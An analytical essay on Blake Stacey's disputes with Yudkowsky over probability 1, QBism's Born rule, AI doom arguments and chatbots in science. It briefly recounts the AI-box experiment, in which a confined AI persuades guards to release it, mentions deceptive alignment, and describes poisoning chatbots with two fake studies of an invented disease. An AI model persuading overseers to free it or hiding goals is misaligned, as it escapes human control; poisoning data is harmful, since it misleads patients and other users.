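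This answers two of Stacey's points. Stacey observes that Jaynes uses 1 as a probability in the second chapter of *Probability Theory*, and that Yudkowsky himself writes amplitudes of absolute value 1 in the quantum physics sequence. But Jaynes uses 1 for conclusions that follow from stated premises, and Yudkowsky's photons and mirrors are idealized. Neither has to be certain that the premises hold in an actual laboratory.

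Scott Alexander developed the distinction in 2010, in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a more than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning, and said his own confidence would be much lower because the model might be wrong. If the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being worthless, and the race is a toss-up in that case, the chance of an upset is about 1 in 2,000, half a million times what the model gives.

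The defense also gives a reason, which the owner of Stacey's clock lacks, for preferring log odds. But it doesn't support the literal claim that 1 is not a probability, because "E or not-E" and P(A|A) = 1 are not factual claims that a later discovery could overturn. Yudkowsky would extend the caution even to logic. He asked the reader who defended the law of non-contradiction whether they would really walk away if every mathematician on Earth offered to explain their mistake. That is a fair question about human fallibility, but dropping 1 from the theory doesn't answer it, because the standard rules require "53 is prime" to have the same probability as "E or not-E", however unreliable a person's arithmetic is.

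### Changing one's mind without Bayes' rule

The defense depends on the assumption that Bayes' rule is the only proper way to change a credence. Stacey rejects that assumption in the papers on QBism, which contain a stronger answer to Yudkowsky than anything in the comments.

Stacey explains in *A Critical, But Hopefully Cordial, QBist Reply to Ballentine* that QBists follow Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, not Jaynes. For this school, a probability is a price at which someone would bet. Someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, spends $1.20 and gets back exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book, and derive the rules of probability as conditions for avoiding one. This gives a simple reason to keep 1 as a probability, since anyone who put "E or not-E" at 0.99 would be willing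 to sell for 99 cents a ticket that always pays $1.

In *FAQBism*, DeBrota and Stacey (2018) explain why they prefer the betting argument to Cox's approach, which Yudkowsky relies on. Cox's approach encourages people to think of a probability as the plausibility of an existing but unknown fact. QBists don't think a quantum measurement uncovers such a fact.

The betting argument applies to the credences a person holds at one time. Stacey (2022), in *The Status of the Bayes Rule in QBism*, illustrates this limit with Alice, who on Sunday assigns a probability of 0.8 to event F happening on Tuesday if event E happens on Monday. If E does happen, Stacey thinks that putting F at 0.8 is a natural choice and often a justified one, but not an obligation. Other things may have happened on Monday that were so calamitous that Alice rethinks her whole view of the world, a possibility that Ramsey raised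 in 1926.

DeBrota and Stacey call people who treat every change of belief as an application of Bayes' rule "dogmatists", though they still held in the same paper that an agent should expect in advance to follow the rule. In a later note, Stacey quoted a paper he wrote with Fuchs in which even that expectation is optional. He also corrects philosophers in the note who describe the collapse of a quantum state as Bayesian updating. For a QBist, collapse is only analogous to updating by Bayes' rule.

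If Stacey is right, Alice can hold a credence of 1 on Sunday and drop it on Monday. But while she holds it, she should accept a bet that pays one cent if she is right and costs her everything she owns if she is wrong. Being free to reconsider on Monday doesn't help if the bet is settled on Sunday night. This is a reason to stay below 1 on ordinary factual questions, and it doesn't depend on Bayes' rule. People can also abuse the freedom to reconsider by deciding to rethink everything whenever they face awkward evidence. Much of the Sequences is about resisting that temptation, and Stacey's short note offers no test for telling a justified rethink from an excuse.

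The two schools also differ on whether evidence should lead people to agree. Objective Bayesians like Jaynes hold that people with the same information should have the same credence. Fuchs and Stacey answer that nobody has a complete inventory of what they know, and that choosing a credence always involves a leap of faith. Prior beliefs matter most where data are scarce, as with estimates of AI doom, but DeBrota and Stacey show that data can even increase disagreement.

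Their example uses a pair of qubits, quantum systems with two distinguishable states. Alice thinks it equally likely that both are in state "0" and that both are in state "plus". Bob thinks the same of "0" and "minus". "Plus" and "minus" are the two possible results of one test, so Alice gives the second qubit a 75% chance of testing "plus" and Bob gives it 25%. They then measure the first qubit with a different test, which never gives 1 for a qubit in state "0", and they get 1. Both follow the standard quantum rule for updating and discard the "0" hypothesis. Alice is now certain the second qubit will test "plus", and Bob is certain it will test "minus".

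One more test will prove one of them wrong by producing a result to which that person gave a probability of zero. Yudkowsky could fairly reply that this is the trap he described, and that neither should have ruled out the other's hypothesis. A QBist would tell the person who was wrong to reconsider.

### The Born rule as a rule for bettors

QBists treat the Born rule as a standard for a person's bets, and in *QBism and the Ithaca Desiderata* (2018), Stacey calls that standard objective even though the probabilities are personal. They write the rule without any amplitudes, in a form that Fuchs and Schack (2013), in *Quantum-Bayesian Coherence*, present as an empirical addition to Bayesian reasoning:

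Q(D) = Σᵢ [(d + 1) P(i) − 1/d] P(D|i)

- *d* is the dimension of the system, which is 2 for a qubit.
- *i* labels the possible outcomes of a reference measurement, the symmetrical kind known as a SIC. There are *d*² of them, and Σᵢ means adding up the terms for all of them.
- P(i) is the person's probability for outcome *i* if they make the reference measurement.
- P(D|i) is their probability for getting result D in a second measurement, supposing that they made the reference measurement first and got *i*.
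- Q(D) is their probability for D if they skip the reference measurement and make the second one directly.

If the reference measurement only revealed an existing fact, skipping it would make no difference, and one could use the ordinary law of total probability and add up P(i) × P(D|i). The second and third columns below give probabilities someone might hold for a qubit. With d = 2, the bracket in the formula becomes 3P(i) − 1/2.

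| Outcome *i* | P(i) | P(D given i) | Classical term | Bracket | Quantum term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/18 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

The classical sum gives D a probability of 2/3, which is correct for someone who makes the reference measurement and ignores its result. The quantum answer is 1, which is correct for someone who never makes that measurement. Fuchs and Stacey see no conflict with ordinary probability theory because these are different experiments, and the theory has no rule connecting an experiment that a person performs with one they only imagine.

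The brackets can be negative, so they are not probabilities. With P = (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), they equal −1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2, and the terms cancel, so Q(D) = 0, whereas the classical sum would be 1/3.

In *Born's rule as a quantum extension of Bayesian coherence* (2020), DeBrota, Fuchs, Jacques Pienaar and Stacey argue that a person whose probabilities violate the Born rule is open to a Dutch book. The argument needs additional assumptions about how the physical world behaves, so violating the rule is not a purely logical error, unlike betting 60 cents on both rain and no rain.

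The 1 in the table is still only a bettor's commitment, but the formula limits how sure a person can be. Suppose someone were certain of outcome 1 in the reference measurement, so that P = (1, 0, 0, 0). The brackets would be 5/2, −1/2, −1/2 and −1/2, and Q(D) would be 2, which is more than any probability can be. For a qubit, nobody who accepts quantum theory can consistently give any outcome of the reference measurement a probability above 1/2.

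## The dispute over AI doom and chatbots

Stacey has said much less about AI doom than about quantum physics or probability. He doesn't seem to have published a sustained reply to Yudkowsky's case for it, and his signed remarks on the subject are jokes and short objections. He has said more about large language models, the text-predicting AI systems behind chatbots.

### The case for AI doom

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the current version of the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that companies and countries are racing to build machines smarter than any person, and that a sufficiently smart AI will develop goals of its own that bring it into conflict with people, who would lose badly. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", everyone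 on Earth will die. They think people can still prevent this by not building one.

In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer for The Argument thinks the premise about losing is the strongest. The reviewer argues that an AI would be the end of humanity if it could do anything any human has ever done, could carry out long-term plans and did not specifically want people to live happily. The case for doom then depends mostly on the premise about goals, which concerns whether developers can make an AI want the right things. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, is less impressed and complains of premises that "aren't fully explained".

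### What Stacey has said about it

In April 2025 a group that included Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The SneerClub thread *Came across this fuckin disaster on Ye Olde LinkedIn* makes fun of a post praising it. The post's author mentioned being one of about 100 experts who gave feedback, and Stacey replied with the slogan from an old breadcrumb advertisement in which a child takes credit for the cooking. Another signed comment attacks the motives behind Alexander's blog, but neither comment addresses the forecast.

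Stacey came closer to an argument a year later, after *The New Yorker* ran a long article on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He posted a list of "Reviewer #2 grievances", named after the stereotypically hostile journal referee. The magazine had written that researchers usually argue a powerful AI would win a contest of wills with a person. Stacey asked which researchers, and added that Yudkowsky is not one. He then imagined humanity looking for someone who could resist an AI's pleas to be let out of its box, and nominated Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who answers requests with "I would prefer not to".

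Yudkowsky once played a confined AI in a series of private chats and persuaded some volunteers to let it out. Stacey's joke makes the argument that persuasion only works on a listener who is open to it, so a stubborn enough guard would not give in. That may be true of one guard, but a company with a valuable AI has many employees, and most of them are there to put it to use. Companies also now routinely connect their AI systems to the internet, so an AI may not need to persuade anyone to let it out.

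Other items on the list are about evidence. The magazine mentioned a paper from late 2022 motivated partly by "deceptive alignment", the worry that an AI might behave well in training while hiding other goals. Stacey guessed which paper it meant and objected that, as far as he knew, it had never passed peer review. He probably guessed wrong, since the paper he had in mind is a preprint from June of that year. He made a stronger point about a drug-discovery model that had suggested forty thousand chemical weapons within hours. To his knowledge, no other researchers had evaluated the suggestions, and a computer's list of molecules shows little until chemists have assessed it. These are reasonable complaints about a magazine article, but they don't address the book's premises.

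### From Yudkowsky's errors to his forecasts

Readers might infer from Stacey's criticism that if Yudkowsky was wrong to say that many-worlds is settled and that 1 is not a probability, there is little reason to believe him about the end of the world.

Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, made a careful version of this case in a 2022 EA Forum post, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He thought that people in effective altruism were giving Yudkowsky's pessimism too much weight and should look at Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his own small team would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was very young at the time, had since rejected much of his early thinking, and had been right to take AI seriously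 long before most experts did.

Garfinkel was writing about deference, and a bad record is evidence against deferring to someone. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 19 on AI doom, a credence of 5%. By Bayes' rule, if Yudkowsky is four times as likely to raise the alarm when the danger is real as when it isn't, his alarm changes the odds to 4 to 19, or about 17%. If he would raise it either way, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the reader stays at 5%. So a bad record can make his testimony worthless, but it can't push the reader below 5% unless he is more likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger.

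The missing factor of 1/√2 in the mirror example has no bearing on AI, but the overconfidence about many-worlds has some bearing, because Yudkowsky refuted one rival, passed over others and declared the question closed. A suspicious reader could check whether the book does the same with the possibilities between perfect control and extinction.

Some critics have read the argument for doom itself. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, chose Yudkowsky and Soares's book as their target because they could find no standard statement of the case. They are hardly disinterested, since they work at Mechanize, a company that wants to automate jobs, and their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. But if the case for doom is unfalsifiable, as they claim, that is a fault regardless of their interests. Another critic estimated a probability for each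 step of the argument and arrived at a 2.6% chance of extinction from AI with the wrong goals. That is far below Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty, but the critic still agreed with them that the situation was dire.

Yudkowsky is no longer alone in defending the premises. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned in an open letter that AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's chatbots, left Google the same year to speak freely about the danger, and has argued that AI may become smarter than people and take control.

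Stacey calls much of this talk "criti-hype", meaning criticism that helps sell a technology by exaggerating its power. That may fit some company announcements, but it doesn't explain a resignation well. A better reason for caution is that many safety researchers learned the arguments from Yudkowsky or from people he influenced, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. Even so, whether developers can control an AI's goals doesn't depend on how well Yudkowsky understands half-silvered mirrors.

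### Chatbots in peer review

Late in 2025, a commenter on awful.systems, very probably Stacey, called the entire research field of AI and machine learning "corrupt" because two of its big conferences, NeurIPS and AAAI, had accepted chatbots as a tool in peer review. The circulating copies of the comment omit the commenter's name.

NeurIPS told reviewers that they could use language models to understand concepts and to check the grammar and phrasing of their reviews. It told them not to share the submissions and held them responsible for what they wrote. AAAI went further for its 2026 conference, announcing a pilot in which each paper would get an additional AI-generated review in the first phase and an AI would summarize the reviewers' discussion at the end.

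The comment is therefore right about what the conferences did, but "corrupt" overstates it. The NeurIPS rule lets reviewers use a chatbot roughly as they would a reference book or a proofreader. A longer comment by the same writer argues more convincingly that the rule relies on reviewers' self-restraint. People who want a machine to rephrase their own sentences are unlikely to rephrase a confidential paper by hand before asking about it. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that chatbots had written 21% of the reviews at another large conference, ICLR, which would almost certainly have required giving them the papers.

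The AAAI pilot went better than the comment would suggest. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the pilot's organizers report that authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to the human ones on technical accuracy, among other things. The respondents were not a random sample, and a review can impress readers and still be wrong. But the organizers labeled the AI reviews and used them in addition to the human ones, which is a sensible way to test a tool.

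### Wrong answers and a fake disease

The same writer also cited a study of how chatbots answer questions about the news, which the European Broadcasting Union coordinated and the BBC led. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. The writer was annoyed that the BBC nevertheless employed a director for generative AI who wanted the tools to succeed.

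The 45% figure is accurate, but it doesn't mean that 45% of the answers were false. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, affected 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies affected 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the total, the other three averaged about 35%. These are bad results for anyone who gets the news from a chatbot. They are weaker evidence about research, where the user is often an expert and can check the answer. They also describe products from mid-2025.

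In April 2026 a post signed blakestacey (2026) relayed a more troubling case from *Nature*. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a skin condition called bixonimania and uploaded two fake studies of it in early 2024. Within weeks major chatbots were describing it as real. Stacey commented that this gave him hope that "we can poison the datasets pertaining to any sufficiently narrow technical topic". The case shows that a chatbot can pick up a falsehood from very few documents when nothing else exists on a subject. But deliberately exploiting that weakness would mislead the people who ask about the subject, and in medicine they could be patients.

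blakestacey had opened the same discussion with a passage from a physics forum on Reddit. According to the passage, language models had "not improved at all" at producing meaningful science in the last year or two, but had become much better at producing meaningless science that looks meaningful. The words are not Stacey's, and he added none of his own.

### AI in mathematics and physics in 2026

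The first half of that passage was already doubtful. Two weeks earlier, Harvard physics professor Schwartz (2026) had published *Vibe physics* on Anthropic's website, describing how he supervised Anthropic's Claude through a calculation in quantum field theory. Schwartz got a paper in two weeks that would usually have taken a year. The paper went through more than 110 drafts, and Claude was sloppy enough that Schwartz found expertise in the field essential for checking its work.

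Then came results that don't depend on anyone's impression. The Jacobian conjecture, which goes back to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is about maps that take a point to another point by means of polynomials. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks volume near each point. Keller's conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a counterexample and credited the model Claude Fable. It sends (x, y, z) to the point with these coordinates:

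- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand. A map that sends three points to one has no inverse, so the conjecture is false. Several mathematicians had independently verified the counterexample by the time Smithsonian Magazine published *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

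Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues checked and shortened the argument.

For longer arguments, mathematicians increasingly use Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's September proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force was written in Lean. Around the turn of the year, another awful.systems user had complained that Lean is no longer safe for checking proofs from untrusted sources, because a Lean file can also run ordinary programs. Stacey called this "darkly funny". Opening a stranger's file does carry that risk, but mathematicians can export the finished proof and run it through a separate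 program that only checks proofs. They still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the theorem they care about.

The physics paper is less clear-cut, because Schwartz supervised the whole calculation and wrote in March that AI was not yet doing science from end to end. Still, the claim that language models can't do meaningful science can no longer be defended. Stacey does not appear to have responded publicly to these results.

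### Slop, credit and control

The second half of the Reddit passage has held up better. In December 2025 the physicist Jonathan Oppenheim, who thinks AI will make great scientists greater, predicted in *We are in the era of Science Slop* that it would also bury many genuine breakthroughs under "a torrent of slop". A model that can do real research can also produce plausible papers faster than anyone can read them. Lean, which checks proofs, helps with this in mathematics, but most of science has no equivalent.

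Disputes over credit have also continued as models have improved. Alon and colleagues traced the crucial ideas in the Erdős result to earlier work by several groups of mathematicians. The journalists in the broadcasting study often found that kind of attribution missing. The proof about fluid flow led to a public dispute. According to *Live Science*, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. In June 2026, 16 researchers from 15 universities published the Leiden Declaration, which calls for rules on transparency, attribution and peer review (Fortune, 2026).

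The companies also decide what outsiders see. When OpenAI released ten proofs from an unreleased model, at a stated cost of under $2,000 each, the programmer Simon Willison was pleased to have the Lean versions but also wanted the prompts. He noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had spent the same money on without success. In October the company released more papers and Lean proofs. The set theorist Asaf Karagila, in *Blog posts from 2026* (2026), found that most colleagues were in no hurry to read them and that people were annoyed at how OpenAI had acted. A field that relies on such models depends on a few companies for its tools. Stacey's worry about institutions applies more strongly when the tools are good, because researchers will find them harder to refuse.

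Stacey's political objection doesn't depend on quality. In his comment about NeurIPS and AAAI, he says that by accepting chatbots the field has "granted fashtech a seat at the bar" ("fashtech" is short for fascist technology). Conferences that adopt a company's product lend the company some respectability, and subscriptions bring it money. But he goes straight from using the tool to having "bought into the ideology", and that step needs an argument, because a mathematician can use Claude to look for a counterexample and still vote against what its makers want.
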